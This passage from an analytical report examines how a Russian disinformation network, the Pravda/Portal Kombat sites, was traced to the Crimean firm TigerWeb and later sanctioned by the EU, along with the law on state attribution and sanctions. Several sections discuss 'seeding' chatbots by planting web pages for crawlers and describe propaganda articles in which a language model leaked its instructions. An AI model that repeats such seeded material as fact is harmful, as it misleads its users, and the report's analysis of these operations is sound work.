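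Analysts then have to say how sure they are. Smith and colleagues compare several scales that turn a score from 0 to 100 into words, and the same score can get different words. A score of 70 means "high" confidence on a scale that Microsoft uses and "medium" in STIX, a common format for exchanging threat data. Smith and colleagues also treat confidence and probability as the same thing, although intelligence analysts usually separate them. An analyst can think it 80 percent likely that Russia ran an operation and still have low confidence in that estimate because it rests on two anonymous accounts.

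Smith and colleagues' fullest worked example uses more than 130,000 messages about corruption in Ukraine from the second half of 2023, from which analysts had picked out 86 incidents as pro-Kremlin. They conclude with high confidence that the Russian state shaped or coordinated the campaign. Some of the evidence is good, above all the instructions that a group called the Digital Army of Russia gave to participants. But the analysts had selected the incidents partly because the claims matched Kremlin messaging, and the assessment then counts that match as evidence of Russian involvement, even though the selection made it inevitable.

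The terms "shaped" and "coordinated" come from a scale that the American researcher Jason Healey devised to rank how involved a state is in a cyberattack. Smith and colleagues adapt the scale to influence operations.

| Stage | What the state does | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited, or prohibited but inadequately | Tries to stop the operation, with or without success | Cooperation with the targeted country |
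| Ignored | Knows about it and does nothing | Long inaction by the authorities |
| Encouraged | Approves as a matter of policy but leaves control to others | Officials endorse or repeat the claims |
| Shaped | Gives some support | Informal contacts; the claims change when the official line does |
| Coordinated | Gives technical or tactical help, often in secret | Contracts, exchanges of information |
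| Ordered | Has a proxy act on its behalf | Instructions, large-scale funding |
| Rogue-conducted | Does not approve, but some of its officials take part | Proof that their superiors had not agreed |
| Executed or integrated | Uses its own staff and resources | Official personnel and infrastructure |

The scale is meant to help politicians decide how hard to respond. It is not a legal test, although its upper stages roughly match one.

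### From a French website to a company in Crimea

VIGINUM analysed the Pravda network between September and December 2023, starting from a single site aimed at France. Four related sites targeted the German-speaking countries, Poland, Spain and the English-speaking countries. All five used one server address in Russia and had the same page code, layout and outgoing links. The operator had registered four of the five domains on 24 June 2023.

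VIGINUM had seen a similar template before, on 41 sites created in 2022 and named mostly after Ukrainian towns. Their code contained the string "ZOV", three letters that Russian forces have used as war symbols. They had the same browser-tab icon as the Pravda sites, and their servers had neighbouring addresses. VIGINUM requested the French site from each of the 255 addresses in that block and found it at one of them. It concluded with a "high degree of confidence" that both groups belonged to one infrastructure. It then used the server addresses to find 147 more portals about Russian and Ukrainian localities, the oldest from 2013, which brought the total to 193.

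A shared server alone would have proved little, since the website of Prigozhin's foundation shared one with 1,700 others. In this case the servers, icon, code, layout and registration date all matched, which chance cannot plausibly explain. But the same similarities would appear if one web developer had built sites for several customers.

The sites behaved like a single automated system. The five aimed at Western countries published 152,464 articles in under three months. Their French Telegram channel posted day and night, up to nine items an hour. Machine translation from Russian turned the name of the French foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, into "la Colonne" ("the column").

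VIGINUM linked the portals to a company called TigerWeb through archived copies of their pages. From 2016, some copies showed TigerWeb's logo at the bottom, after the Russian words for "development and technical support". Copies from 2014 had a Gmail address there instead, which VIGINUM traced to Yevgeny Shevchenko, who founded TigerWeb in 2015 in Simferopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. The company's public list of projects includes restaurants and sports clubs but no news portals. However, on another page of its website, the word "Luhansk" linked to an address containing the name of one of the 41 wartime sites.

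This is good evidence that TigerWeb built and maintained the network. The company's logo and its founder's email address appeared on the older portals, linking them directly to TigerWeb. The newer Pravda sites are tied to the company only indirectly, through infrastructure they share with those portals. The evidence does not identify a customer. VIGINUM hypothesizes that TigerWeb may be a service provider working for an unidentified operator.

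### The four criteria of foreign digital interference

VIGINUM concluded in both reports that the network met the criteria for "foreign digital interference", a term that the French government defined by decree in July 2021. The government's *Stratégie nationale de lutte contre les manipulations de l'information d'origine étrangère 2026-2030* lists four criteria, all of which an operation must meet. A foreign actor must be involved, directly or indirectly. The operation must spread manifestly inaccurate or misleading factual claims. It must spread them, or intend to, in a way that is artificial or automated, massive and deliberate. It must also be capable of harming the nation's fundamental interests.

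The foreign-actor criterion is the easiest to meet in this case. The decree does not require the actor to be a state, so a private web company in Simferopol is enough, whether or not anyone in Moscow pays it. VIGINUM has since accepted weaker evidence. In a case from the French municipal elections of March 2026, it relied on Hebrew characters in a website's metadata, a TikTok account located in Israel, and shared hashtags and posts from a pro-Israel organisation to conclude that a foreign actor was at least indirectly involved. Its investigation turned towards a private Israeli firm called Blackcore. Operators can fake such evidence. A speaker at an Assemblée nationale inquiry into foreign interference warned that false fronts are constantly used in cyberattacks, where one state may use a hacking tool associated with another to shift the blame.

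The reports document the falsity of the claims least well. They describe the portals as praising the invasion and calling Ukraine's leaders corrupt or Nazis. They also call the content repeatedly inaccurate or misleading, but they do not test the articles one by one, and much of what the network copies is ordinary news or opinion. This matters less in practice than the wording suggests. Nicolas Roche, who heads the SGDSN, the defence and security secretariat to which VIGINUM belongs, told deputies that the content criterion exists but is not a major one, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 40* (2026). He said the essential criteria are inauthentic amplification and the gravity of the threat.

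The evidence of amplification is very strong. The operator used automatic copying to publish 152,464 articles on a massive scale through five sites, and the choice of sources for each target country shows that this was deliberate.

Harm to the nation's fundamental interests is harder to judge. The French criminal code defines those interests broadly, to include the country's independence, its security and the means of its defence and diplomacy. An effort to weaken French support for Ukraine plausibly concerns diplomacy and defence. But the French site had only about 10,700 visits in November 2023, the fewest of the five, and its social media posts drew almost no reaction. VIGINUM could still find the criterion met, because the decree requires only potential harm.

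The four criteria define what VIGINUM may investigate. They create no offence, and a finding that an operation meets them carries no penalty. VIGINUM does not apply the label to every case it detects. In 2024, it detected 259 inauthentic phenomena and linked 174 of them to foreign digital interference.

The French criteria also fit some ways of seeding chatbots better than others. VIGINUM's *Défis et opportunités de l'intelligence artificielle* quotes the decree's fuller wording, under which the claims must spread through an online service open to the public. The Pravda sites are such a service, so the criteria apply whether a person or a crawler reads them. A harder case would be a careful operator who placed five well-made pages on a topic with no other sources. Chatbots might repeat them to thousands of people, although he had published very little and automated nothing. VIGINUM would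 have to argue that he intended massive and artificial distribution and was relying on the chatbots to provide it. If the pages were true, they would fall outside the French definition, but the EU's definition of FIMI could still cover them.

### How close TigerWeb is to the Russian state

VIGINUM cites several links between TigerWeb and the Russian authorities, and most are weak. From March 2015 to March 2016 Shevchenko was a project manager at Krymtechnologii, an enterprise under the Crimean information ministry whose products included a website celebrating the annexation. VIGINUM calls this job a key to understanding the network, but he had already been running news portals since at least 2013. In 2020 he came second in the regional round of a web developers' competition, and a Crimean minister presented the prizes. TigerWeb also built a website for the Crimean football federation, which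 the Russian sports ministry sponsors. A successful web company in a small region could easily have all these connections without taking orders from anyone.

The United States says that the GRU, Russian military intelligence, runs Inforos, a group of Russian-language sites. Inforos and the Pravda network both registered many sites in 2013, few over the next five years and many again from late 2018. The Pravda sites also republished work by a contributor to a French-language site with ties to Inforos. VIGINUM treats the similar timing as a sign of a possible connection, but it also suggests that Shevchenko paused registrations because of his job and the launch of his company, in which case the similarity would be a coincidence. VIGINUM says that it cannot formally establish a direct link.

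From October 2023, 304 automated accounts from another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, shared six links to Pravda articles on X. This suggests that the people behind Doppelgänger found the articles useful, but it does not mean that they helped produce them.

The network's switch from local news to war propaganda straight after the invasion is better evidence. On Healey's scale, a shift that follows official policy this closely suggests a state-shaped operation. The network also has no visible way of paying for itself, with five Western sites averaging about 31,000 visits a month, so somebody is probably funding it. But copying by script is cheap, and a patriotic web developer might pay for it himself.

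On the published evidence, the network belongs somewhere between "encouraged" and "shaped". Nobody has published evidence of a contract, a payment or an instruction, and without one of these an analyst cannot safely assign a higher level of state responsibility. The evidence linking the network to the company was still strong enough for the EU to impose sanctions.

### What leaked prompts say about authorship

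Operators who write with AI sometimes leave traces that do not appear in server records. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, August 2026) analysed 2,646 French articles from 84 fake news sites and compared them with 2,385 articles from the publisher of *Ouest-France*, a large French newspaper. The fake sites belonged to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that, unlike the Pravda network, produces its own material. It spreads much of this material through a group of websites called CopyCop.

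Fifty of the 84 sites had at least one article in which a language model had left remarks about its instructions. In 115 cases the model commented on the task itself. One article contained a complete checklist of ten instructions, with a note on how the model had carried out each. The instructions included rewriting an existing article in French, removing references to other media, condemning Emmanuel Macron and Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and presenting Vladimir Putin favourably. The rest of the collection is consistent with these instructions. The fake articles quoted other people about a third as often as the real ones did, and nearly 10 percent shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5 percent of the real ones.

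The counts are approximate because the team used another language model to find the leaks and did not check its results against human judgements. The checklist makes it about as certain as possible, without the operator's files, that a machine generated the text. The instructions also show political intent, which researchers normally have to guess from the finished text.

Icard and colleagues then tried to identify the model that wrote the propaganda. They used RAIDAR, a method that assumes a language model makes fewer changes when it rewrites machine-made text than when it rewrites human text. Insikt Group, the research arm of the security company Recorded Future, had already named three versions of Meta's Llama 3 as likely candidates. All three changed the propaganda less than the newspaper articles, as predicted. So did two models from the Mistral family that nobody had suspected, and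 one of them showed the largest difference of all. Google's Gemma showed the opposite pattern, and Alibaba's Qwen showed no clear difference. The test therefore narrows the list of candidates a little, but it cannot single out Llama.

Even if investigators knew for certain which model was used, they would learn little about who was responsible. Anyone can download Llama 3 and run it on a private computer, without an account that Meta could trace. The checklist contains someone's instructions but not that person's name, employer or country, and someone who wanted to frame Russia could have written the same instructions. Icard and colleagues rely on VIGINUM and Insikt Group for the link to Storm-1516, which those groups established by other means. Leaked prompts are most useful for connecting sites with each other. If the same unusual instruction appears on two sites, the same people probably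 run both, so investigators who identify the owner of one can then investigate the other.

### When an operation counts as the state's own conduct

The International Law Commission, a body of jurists that advises the United Nations, set out the main rules on legal attribution in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as customary law. Under them, a state is responsible if conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations.

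Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs, including its ministries, armies and intelligence services, is the conduct of the state. Under Article 7, this holds even if an official exceeded their orders, as long as they acted in an official capacity. Most operations that Healey's scale classes as rogue would therefore legally be the state's, although politically the claim that they were rogue looks like an excuse. Under Article 8, the conduct of private persons counts as the state's if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A state can also make private conduct its own by acknowledging and adopting it afterwards, but praising it is not enough.

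The International Court of Justice has read "control" narrowly. In 1986 it held that abuses by the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua, were not attributable to the United States. The United States had financed, trained and supplied the rebels, but it had not had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser test of overall control for organised armed groups, but in 2007 the International Court declined to adopt that test for state responsibility.

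By this standard, "encouraged" and "shaped" operations are not attributable to the state, and "coordinated" ones are attributable only if the state's help amounts to control over the specific operation. Storm-1516 could qualify because the *Stratégie nationale* says that a Russian intelligence service very probably runs it. An intelligence service is an organ of the state, so no further proof of control would be necessary. TigerWeb is a private company, so a government would need evidence that Russian officials told it what to do. RT and RIA Novosti are not automatically organs of the state either, since state ownership alone does not make a company's conduct attributable to the state.

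The Nicaragua case also offers a way around this obstacle. The court did not attribute the contras' acts to the United States, but it found that the United States had broken international law by arming and training them, because that support was its own act. If a Russian agency were paying TigerWeb, the payment would likewise be Russia's conduct even though the articles were not. A government would then have to show that financing such a network breaches an international obligation.

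### Whether misleading a chatbot could be coercion

The obligation governments usually have in mind is the ban on intervention. A state may not use coercion to interfere in matters that another state is entitled to decide freely, such as its political system and foreign policy. In the Nicaragua judgment, the court called coercion the essence of the prohibition. Ordinary persuasion is lawful, and on the usual view much lying is too.

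Planting web pages that make a chatbot give answers its developer did not want is not in itself coercive, because a model has no sovereignty. An operator would breach the rule against intervention only if misleading the model deprived a state of control over one of its own decisions. The AI company would usually be a private firm in a third country, and its crawlers would have collected the pages without any pressure from the operator.

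Some people think seeding could count as coercion because it is secret. A voter who asks a chatbot does not know that a foreign service planted part of the answer. They argue that covert deception goes beyond persuasion because it removes the information that people need to resist it. Some governments have moved in this direction. In 2022 Suella Braverman, then the British attorney general, said that coercion can include depriving a state of control over matters it is free to decide, even without forcing it to act in a particular way. New Zealand's government suggested in 2020 that a prolonged disinformation campaign could break the rule against intervention if it significantly undermined the response to a pandemic. In 2021 Germany's government compared disinformation that deliberately incites riots and so disrupts an election to support for insurgents.

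The traditional view is that deception is not coercion, because a deceived person still makes up his own mind. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which international experts set out how existing law applies to cyber operations, distinguishes coercion from persuasion, criticism and propaganda. Many governments broadcast to foreign audiences, some covertly, so a broad rule would cover their own operations too. The British, New Zealand and German examples all involve serious disruption of a state's functions, and the known effects of seeding are far smaller.

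The traditional view is more convincing for the claims that researchers have traced from the Pravda network to chatbots. A false story about Zelenskyy and Truth Social may lower a reader's opinion of him, but it doesn't take a decision away from anyone. By contrast, if an operator got chatbots to give many voters in one region the wrong polling day, those people would lose their votes whatever their political views, and the effect would be close to tampering with the election. Even then, the injured government would have to prove that the operator's pages had caused the answers, that the answers had kept people from voting, and that the operator's conduct was attributable to a state.

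These conditions help explain why governments seldom attempt legal attribution. Its main advantage is that it allows countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may take to make another state stop a breach of international law. A government can usually expel diplomats, publish a report or freeze a company's assets under its own sanctions law without legal attribution.

### Who attributes now

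France has the most formal system for technical attribution. VIGINUM had 56 staff at the end of 2024, and Roche told the deputies that it is not an intelligence service and works only from open information. Its findings are therefore unusually easy to check, since anyone can look up the archived pages that led to TigerWeb. Relying on open information also limits what VIGINUM can find, because a contract or bank transfer between a Russian agency and its supplier would not normally be on the open web.

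The decision to name a sponsor is separate from VIGINUM's analysis. According to the *Stratégie nationale*, the government uses naming as a strategic tool, depending on the effect it wants, such as deterrence or agreement among allies. It can name the sponsor publicly, privately or together with other countries. The SGDSN and the foreign ministry coordinate the response. This separation protects VIGINUM's analysts from pressure to name a state, but it also means that readers cannot infer from official silence that the analysts found nothing.

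Until 2026, VIGINUM could collect data only from platforms with more than five million French visitors a month. The list of these platforms had 16 entries, including Google Search and Bing but no chatbot. A decree of February 2026 removed the threshold because VIGINUM had noticed that operations often start on small platforms. The decree lets VIGINUM keep data for longer. Roche also told the deputies that deepfakes are fairly easy to detect and that the deeper problem is the manipulation of AI models themselves.

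In the municipal elections a month later, VIGINUM found at least four foreign operations, all with very little reach. In an interview with IRIS (2026), a French foreign-policy institute, VIGINUM's Anne-Sophie Dhiver said two of the four came from Storm-1516 and Matriochka, which were already known to be pro-Russian. VIGINUM could draw on years of records of how each one works to make these attributions.

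At the EU level, the EEAS publishes analysis and classifies channels by how closely they are tied to a state. Its Exposure Matrix, introduced in March 2025, gives analysts a common method for this classification. The EEAS cannot attribute an operation to a state on behalf of the whole EU unless the 27 governments agree, though each government may also make its own attribution. The EU therefore describes techniques and networks more readily than it identifies who ordered an operation.

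In Britain the foreign ministry usually announces attributions, drawing on the work of the intelligence services. Officials use a "probability yardstick" that gives words fixed meanings, such as 80 to 90 percent for "highly likely". The public learns the conclusion and its probability but seldom sees the evidence. Smith and colleagues cite an exception: after the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, the government named two GRU officers within six months. The use of a nerve agent justified disclosures that a network of websites probably would not justify.

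The United States used to publish some of the most detailed attributions. In September 2024 its Justice Department released internal documents of the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor, when it seized 32 domains used in the Doppelgänger campaign. In 2025 the government closed or cut back several of the offices that did this work. In February Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio shut the State Department's office for countering foreign information manipulation, the successor to its Global Engagement Center, which he accused of censoring Americans. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that other units would absorb the remaining work of the Foreign Malign Influence Center.

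Prosecutors can still bring charges, and the Treasury can still impose sanctions. American intelligence services can still collect messages and payment records that VIGINUM cannot, but fewer officials are now assigned to turn them into findings that the public and other governments can use.

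## Sanctions on operators

On 15 July 2025, 17 months after VIGINUM traced the Pravda network to TigerWeb, the EU sanctioned the company and its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko. It did so by *listing* them, which means adding their names to a sanctions list with a published statement of reasons. A listing requires no trial or criminal offence, so governments can use it against people in Russia or occupied Crimea whom European police cannot arrest.

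The EU's legal basis for these sanctions is *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/2642*. The Council of the EU, where ministers of the member states meet, adopted it in October 2024 in response to what it calls Russia's destabilising activities. The EU had already sanctioned some Russian propagandists, but under rules written for the war in Ukraine. The 2024 regulation also covers operations against the EU itself.

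### How a listing works

A member state or the EU's foreign-policy chief proposes a name for the sanctions list and supplies evidence, and all 27 governments must agree. The Council then publishes the name and the reasons in an annex to the regulation. It must give the reasons to the person, or publish a notice if it has no address for them, and consider any reply. It reviews the list at least every 12 months.

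Anyone bound by EU law must freeze any money or other assets they hold that belong to a listed person, and must not make money or "economic resources" available to that person, even indirectly. Economic resources are assets of any kind that someone could exchange for money, goods or services. Listed individuals also face a travel ban, according to the European Council's *EU lists 9 individuals & 6 entities, incl. RTRS and Tigerweb* (2025).

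These rules apply to everyone in the EU, to EU citizens and companies anywhere, and to foreign companies for the business they do in the EU. They do not apply to a Russian bank that holds TigerWeb's account or a Russian agency that pays it. Each member state sets its own penalties. A firm is not liable if it did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking the rules. However, the Council warned in the preamble that a firm cannot use this defence if it has skipped simple checks.

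An EU company could help a website operator most by supplying domain names and server space. A domain name is an asset that can be sold, so an EU company that sold one to TigerWeb would probably breach the ban. Renting out server space looks more like a service, and the ban does not mention services. But TigerWeb would be paying with frozen funds, so a careful hosting firm would refuse the order.

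AI companies can comply with the freeze and still use the network's pages, because linking to a Pravda article or crawling it involves no payment. An AI company would breach the ban if it bought the articles from TigerWeb as training data, but it has no reason to buy what it can collect for free. The Pravda sites have no visible income, which weakens the argument that links benefit them indirectly by sending them readers.

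### What the Council has to show

To list a person under Article 2(3), the Council must show that they are responsible for, support, benefit from or facilitate actions or policies "attributable to the Government of the Russian Federation". The actions or policies must undermine or threaten a country's sovereignty or independence, or democracy, stability or security in the EU, a member state, an international organisation or another country. They must do so through one of eight kinds of conduct, which include violence, sabotage and the use of "information manipulation and interference". The Council may also list people who support or are associated with anyone it can list on these grounds.

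The regulation originally required the manipulation to be "coordinated" and the policies to be "by" the Russian government. In May 2025, *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/964* (2025) deleted "coordinated", replaced "by" with "attributable to", and added people who are merely "involved in" or "facilitating" such policies. The deletion could matter for seeding, because someone working alone who planted a few pages on a neglected topic could have argued under the 2024 text that nothing was coordinated, and that argument is no longer available.

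The Council did not define information manipulation in the regulation. The EEAS defines FIMI as manipulative, intentional and coordinated behaviour, but the regulation does not include that definition and has been broader on one of those three points since May 2025. A court would have to decide whether information manipulation covers publishing true articles under a false identity or openly repeating Kremlin arguments.

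Article 2(3) uses "attributable" more narrowly than the law of state responsibility does. The policy must be attributable to the state, but TigerWeb's conduct need not be, and the listed person only has to help advance that policy. Weakening European support for Ukraine is clearly Russian government policy. On this reading, the Council can list TigerWeb without proving that anyone in Moscow gave it instructions.

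The criteria therefore cover seeding. A threat is enough, so the Council does not have to prove that a chatbot repeated the material, that the operator wanted it to, or that a reader believed the answer. An operator who publishes manipulative material in support of a Russian policy meets the criteria whether people or crawlers read it.

However, they apply only to Russian policy. The strongest evidence that state messaging has changed commercial models concerns Chinese domestic media, and the Council cannot list anyone for that under this regulation. The Council's sanctions against cyberattacks apply to any country, but they cover interference with computer systems or data without the owner's permission. An operator who publishes pages on his own website for crawlers to collect has not interfered with anyone's system.

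### The entries for Shevchenko and TigerWeb

In its entry on Shevchenko, the Council describes him as an experienced web developer who founded TigerWeb, the company that runs Portal Kombat. It says that Portal Kombat spreads pro-Russian content and targets several Western countries, including France, through "so-called 'informational portals'". It concludes that he is responsible for, implements and supports Russian government policies that threaten stability and security in the EU, by engaging in or facilitating coordinated information manipulation.

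TigerWeb's own entry repeats most of this. The Council says that the company "operates" the project and concludes that it is "involved in the implementation" of Russian policies, a weaker phrase than the one it used for Shevchenko. The entry adds a reference to possible harm to countries outside the EU. It also gives the company's address in Simferopol and a registration date of 2019, although VIGINUM dates the company's founding to 2015. Shevchenko may have worked under the TigerWeb name before he registered the company.

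Neither entry mentions AI, chatbots, search engines or training data. The Council did not need to mention them, since running the sites was enough to justify the listings. NewsGuard and the American Sunlight Project had both published their claims about the network and chatbots by July 2025, so the subject was already public. Leaving it out was probably sensible, because the Council would have had to defend a disputed claim about intent in court and would have gained nothing from it.

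The omission still matters because a statement of reasons is one of the few places where 27 governments formally agree on what an operation did. Since this one does not mention seeding, a regulator cannot cite it to show that the network endangers chatbot users. The entry does not help AI companies block the Pravda sites either. Its only web address is TigerWeb's own, tigerweb.ru, so a company that screens sources against the sanctions list would need the lists that VIGINUM and CheckFirst publish to find those sites.

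The Council went further than the published evidence by calling TigerWeb the operator of the sites, since VIGINUM had left open whether the company ran them for someone else. The Council's entry on TigerWeb mentions the Russian state only in the concluding sentence, and it gives no fact that connects the company to the state, such as a payment, a contract or a meeting with an official. Other entries include such a fact. For example, the Council describes Artem Kureev, whom it listed in December 2024, as an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, who paid for pro-Russian articles.

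Both entries also still contain the word "coordinated", which the Council had removed from the criteria two months earlier. This makes the Council's task slightly harder than necessary, but it should not matter in practice because VIGINUM has very good evidence that a single automated system is behind all the sites.

### AI in other listings

By 16 March 2026 the Council had listed 69 people and 17 organisations under the regulation. Its reasons mention AI for two of them, both times as a tool for making content. The Council says the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, used AI to make deepfake videos. The December 2025 entry for John Mark Dougan mentions "AI-generated deepfake content" on his fake news sites. The Council did not cite his talk to Russian officials about changing AI worldwide, although NewsGuard had already quoted from it.

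The most recent large group of listings concerns the Social Design Agency (SDA), the company with the best-documented plans to influence chatbots. *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the EU listed the agency, 24 of its staff and six other pro-Kremlin figures. The staff range from Andrey Perla, whom the EU calls the agency's chief ideologue, to caricaturists and a system administrator. The Council alleges that the agency needs approval for its major operations from Sergey Kiriyenko, a deputy head of Russia's presidential administration, and that officials including Sofia Zakharova oversee its daily work. TigerWeb's entry lacks this kind of link to the state.

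The Council also accuses the agency of cloning news websites and creating Wikipedia-style platforms. The agency's leaked plans list chatbots among the intended readers of such platforms, but neither Martin's account of the reasons nor the summary in the Council of the EU's *Russia's FIMI and malicious cyber activities* (2026) mentions chatbots.

| Party and date of listing | Conduct in the reasons | Link to the Russian state in the reasons | AI in the reasons |
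|---|---|---|---|
| Stark Industries, May 2025 | Provided web hosting that hid its customers' activity | Customers with state backing | None |
| TigerWeb and Shevchenko, July 2025 | Ran the Portal Kombat sites | Only the general conclusion | None |
| Center for Geopolitical Expertise, July 2025 | Made false stories and supported hundreds of fake news sites | Alleged money from the GRU | Tool for making deepfakes |
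| John Mark Dougan, December 2025 | Ran the CopyCop sites | Reports that link him to the GRU | Deepfakes on his sites |
| Social Design Agency, November 2026 | Cloned news sites and built imitation encyclopedias | Kremlin approval of major operations | None that Martin reports |

Britain, Canada and the United States have sanctioned many of the same people. Britain sanctioned the SDA in October 2024 and had listed 22 of the 24 employees before the EU acted. Canada had listed two of the six media figures. The US Treasury sanctioned the SDA in March 2024 and the Center for Geopolitical Expertise on 31 December 2024.

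The Treasury's reasons for sanctioning the think tank gave more detail about AI than the EU's did seven months later. It said that the GRU had paid for a network of at least 100 websites and for a server on which the think tank ran its own generative AI tools, to avoid foreign hosting companies that might have blocked it. This too concerned AI as a means of producing content, and the Treasury did not accuse anyone of targeting chatbots. The evidence is still relevant to seeding, because tools that write articles cheaply can also fill data voids.

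The legal threshold for imposing sanctions differs by jurisdiction. British ministers need only reasonable grounds to suspect that a person is involved in the activity the sanctions target. US courts usually uphold a designation unless it was arbitrary or lacked substantial evidence. EU governments must agree unanimously and then defend the facts before judges who examine them more closely than US courts do.

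### Servers, hosts and payment firms

In May 2025 the Council added two tools aimed at the infrastructure behind an operation. Article 1a lets it ban all transactions involving a specific physical asset, such as a ship, a building or "physical elements of digital and communication networks". An asset qualifies if it is used for destabilising activities, including information manipulation, that are attributable to the Russian government or benefit it, or if someone already on the sanctions list owns or operates it. The Council could therefore name a server or data centre, and nobody bound by EU law could then rent, repair or buy it.

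Article 1a is poorly suited to the Pravda network. The Council has to identify the equipment precisely, and an operator can copy a website to another server in an afternoon. VIGINUM found the network's Western sites on a server in Russia, and few EU companies would have any reason to deal with that server. The parts of the operation that are hard to replace, such as domain names that search engines have already indexed, are intangible, so Article 1a does not cover them. The measure would work better against equipment like the think tank's AI server, if the owner had bought expensive hardware and needed foreign parts.

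Article 1b lets the Council ban transactions with banks and crypto companies outside the EU that process payments for destabilising activities, and with any company that gives technical or operational assistance to the people behind them. This would cover a firm that sells domains to the operator or protects its servers from attack and, on the wording, one that supplies it with translation software. The text does not require any of these companies to know what their customers are doing, which is harsh, although the Council decides case by case whom to name.

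An AI company whose chatbot cites Pravda pages is not a helper in this sense, because it assists its users and has no dealings with TigerWeb. A company that sold TigerWeb an account for translating articles would be closer to being one. But closing the account would solve the problem, and banning all business with a major AI company would hurt its European customers far more than it would hurt TigerWeb.

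As of 16 March 2026 the Council had not named anything under Article 1a or anyone under Article 1b. Martin describes the bans on dealing in servers and network equipment as something the EU could use against the SDA in future. The Council had already used the main list against a hosting company. On the day it created Article 1b, it listed Stark Industries, a web host with a letterbox address in London, together with its owner and its chief executive. It accused the company of providing services "intended to hide" manipulation and cyberattacks from European authorities. This alleged intent distinguishes Stark from an ordinary host that rents a server to a customer it has never checked. The Council would find it much harder to justify freezing the assets of such a host.

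### What the Council must prove in court

A person on the EU sanctions list can ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts in Luxembourg, to annul the listing, and can appeal its ruling to the Court of Justice. Russians and companies in Crimea can do this too. Anyone listed has about two months to sue, and each decision to keep them on the list starts a new period.

The main rules come from the *Kadi* judgment of 2013. The Court of Justice held that the authority must show that its reasons are well founded, and that the listed person does not have to disprove them. Judges check whether the facts have a sufficiently solid basis. One reason is enough to sustain a listing if it is specific, is supported by evidence and meets the criteria. The evidence can be indirect, and in later cases about Syria the court accepted a set of specific and consistent indications, which may include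 press reports. But the Council can defend a listing in court only on the reasons it published.

If Shevchenko sued, the Council could probably defend its claim that TigerWeb is behind the sites, since anyone can check the archived pages VIGINUM relied on. The link to the Russian state would be harder to defend. The Council could argue that the network copies mostly from Russian state agencies, that it turned to the war the day after the invasion, and that this supports government policy whoever pays for it. Shevchenko could argue for a stricter reading of Article 2(3), under which the manipulation itself must be part of what the Russian government does, which would exclude a patriotic web developer acting alone. The Council's reading fits the words "supporting" and "facilitating" better, and I expect judges would accept it, though they might still object that the Council's stated reasons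 contain no fact about the state.

No court seems to have ruled yet on a listing for information manipulation under the 2024 regulation. The rulings of autumn 2026 concern other sanctions lists, but the judges apply the same standard of proof to all of them, and the Council has won some cases and lost others. In November the Court of Justice dismissed an appeal by German Khan, a co-founder of the Russian conglomerate Alfa Group, and upheld a finding that there were sufficient grounds to keep him listed, according to The Moscow Times' *EU Court Rejects Russian Billionaire German Khan's Sanctions Appeal* (2026). Euronews' *Putin's regime not enough to freeze Russia-linked firms, EU rules* (2026) reports on another case, in which the judges found that the autocratic nature of Putin's rule does not by itself justify freezing the assets of companies with links to Russia. If judges took the same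 approach to TigerWeb, the Council could not fill the gap in its reasons by pointing out that Russian companies do what the Kremlin wants.

A person who wins in court can still remain on the EU sanctions list. The Court of Justice confirmed in November that the EU had wrongly sanctioned the Moldovan oligarch Vladimir Plahotniuc in May 2023, but he remains on an updated list, according to The Insider's *EU loses court battle over sanctions against convicted Moldovan oligarch Vladimir Plahotniuc* (2026). Meduza's *EU court overturns 2024 and 2025 sanctions decisions against former Russian senator* (2026) reports the same outcome for Oleg Tkach. This can happen because a court annuls particular decisions, and by the time it rules, the Council may have adopted a newer one with better reasons or evidence.

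### Listings that look like punishment for speech

Critics of the regulation say the Council has used it to sanction people for their speech. Their best example is Jacques Baud, a former Swiss army colonel and analyst who lives in Brussels. The Council sanctioned him in December 2025, calling him a regular guest on pro-Russian programmes and a "mouthpiece" for Russian propaganda. The only claim it cited was that Ukraine had orchestrated its own invasion in order to join NATO. The claim is absurd, but he made it openly under his own name, and the entry does not mention money, instructions, false identities or fake accounts.

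The case of Hüseyin Doğru, a German and Turkish citizen in Berlin, is more mixed. He founded the company behind RED, a group of media platforms. The Council says RED has close financial and organisational ties to Russian state media, spread false information to create discord in Germany, and coordinated with people who had occupied a university so that it could publish their images. The ties and the coordination go beyond opinion, but the Council also cites posts on his personal accounts, which are harder to separate from ordinary political speech.

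An EU sanctions listing is severe for people who live in the EU. They need official permission to use their own money for food and rent, and an employer or friend who pays them breaks the law. Critics add that the Council imposes these sanctions without a trial, based on a term it has never defined.

The Council of the EU usually answers that sanctions are preventive and temporary, that they respond to a person's role in Russian policy and not to an opinion, and that the person can go to court. It has written little about free expression. In the 2024 preamble it mentioned the rights to a remedy, a defence and data protection, but not freedom of expression. It addressed that freedom in May 2025, but only for the new ban on broadcasting by named outlets. It cited the gravity of Russia's campaign and noted that the outlets' staff could still do research and interviews.

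The General Court has given the Council some support. In 2017 it upheld the listing of Dmitry Kiselyov, the head of a Russian state news agency, under the Ukraine sanctions. It accepted that propaganda for the war could justify restricting his freedom of expression. It reasoned in part that he lived and worked in Russia, where the sanctions did not stop him from speaking. That reasoning does not help the Council against someone who lives in Brussels or Berlin. Unlike Baud, Kiselyov also held a state post.

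The objection is strong against Baud's entry but weak against TigerWeb's. TigerWeb uses scripts to copy other people's articles onto websites that it presents as local news portals, so it is hard to say whose opinion the sanctions suppress. But the Council described this badly, since "disseminates pro-Russian content" would also fit an honest blogger. Its reasons would be easier to defend if they listed the automation, hidden ownership and imitation of local news that make the network manipulative. The same caution would apply if the Council ever cited chatbots in a listing. When a chatbot repeats someone's article, it shows how an AI company chooses its sources, and it would be unfair to hold that against an author who published openly.

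### The network after the listing

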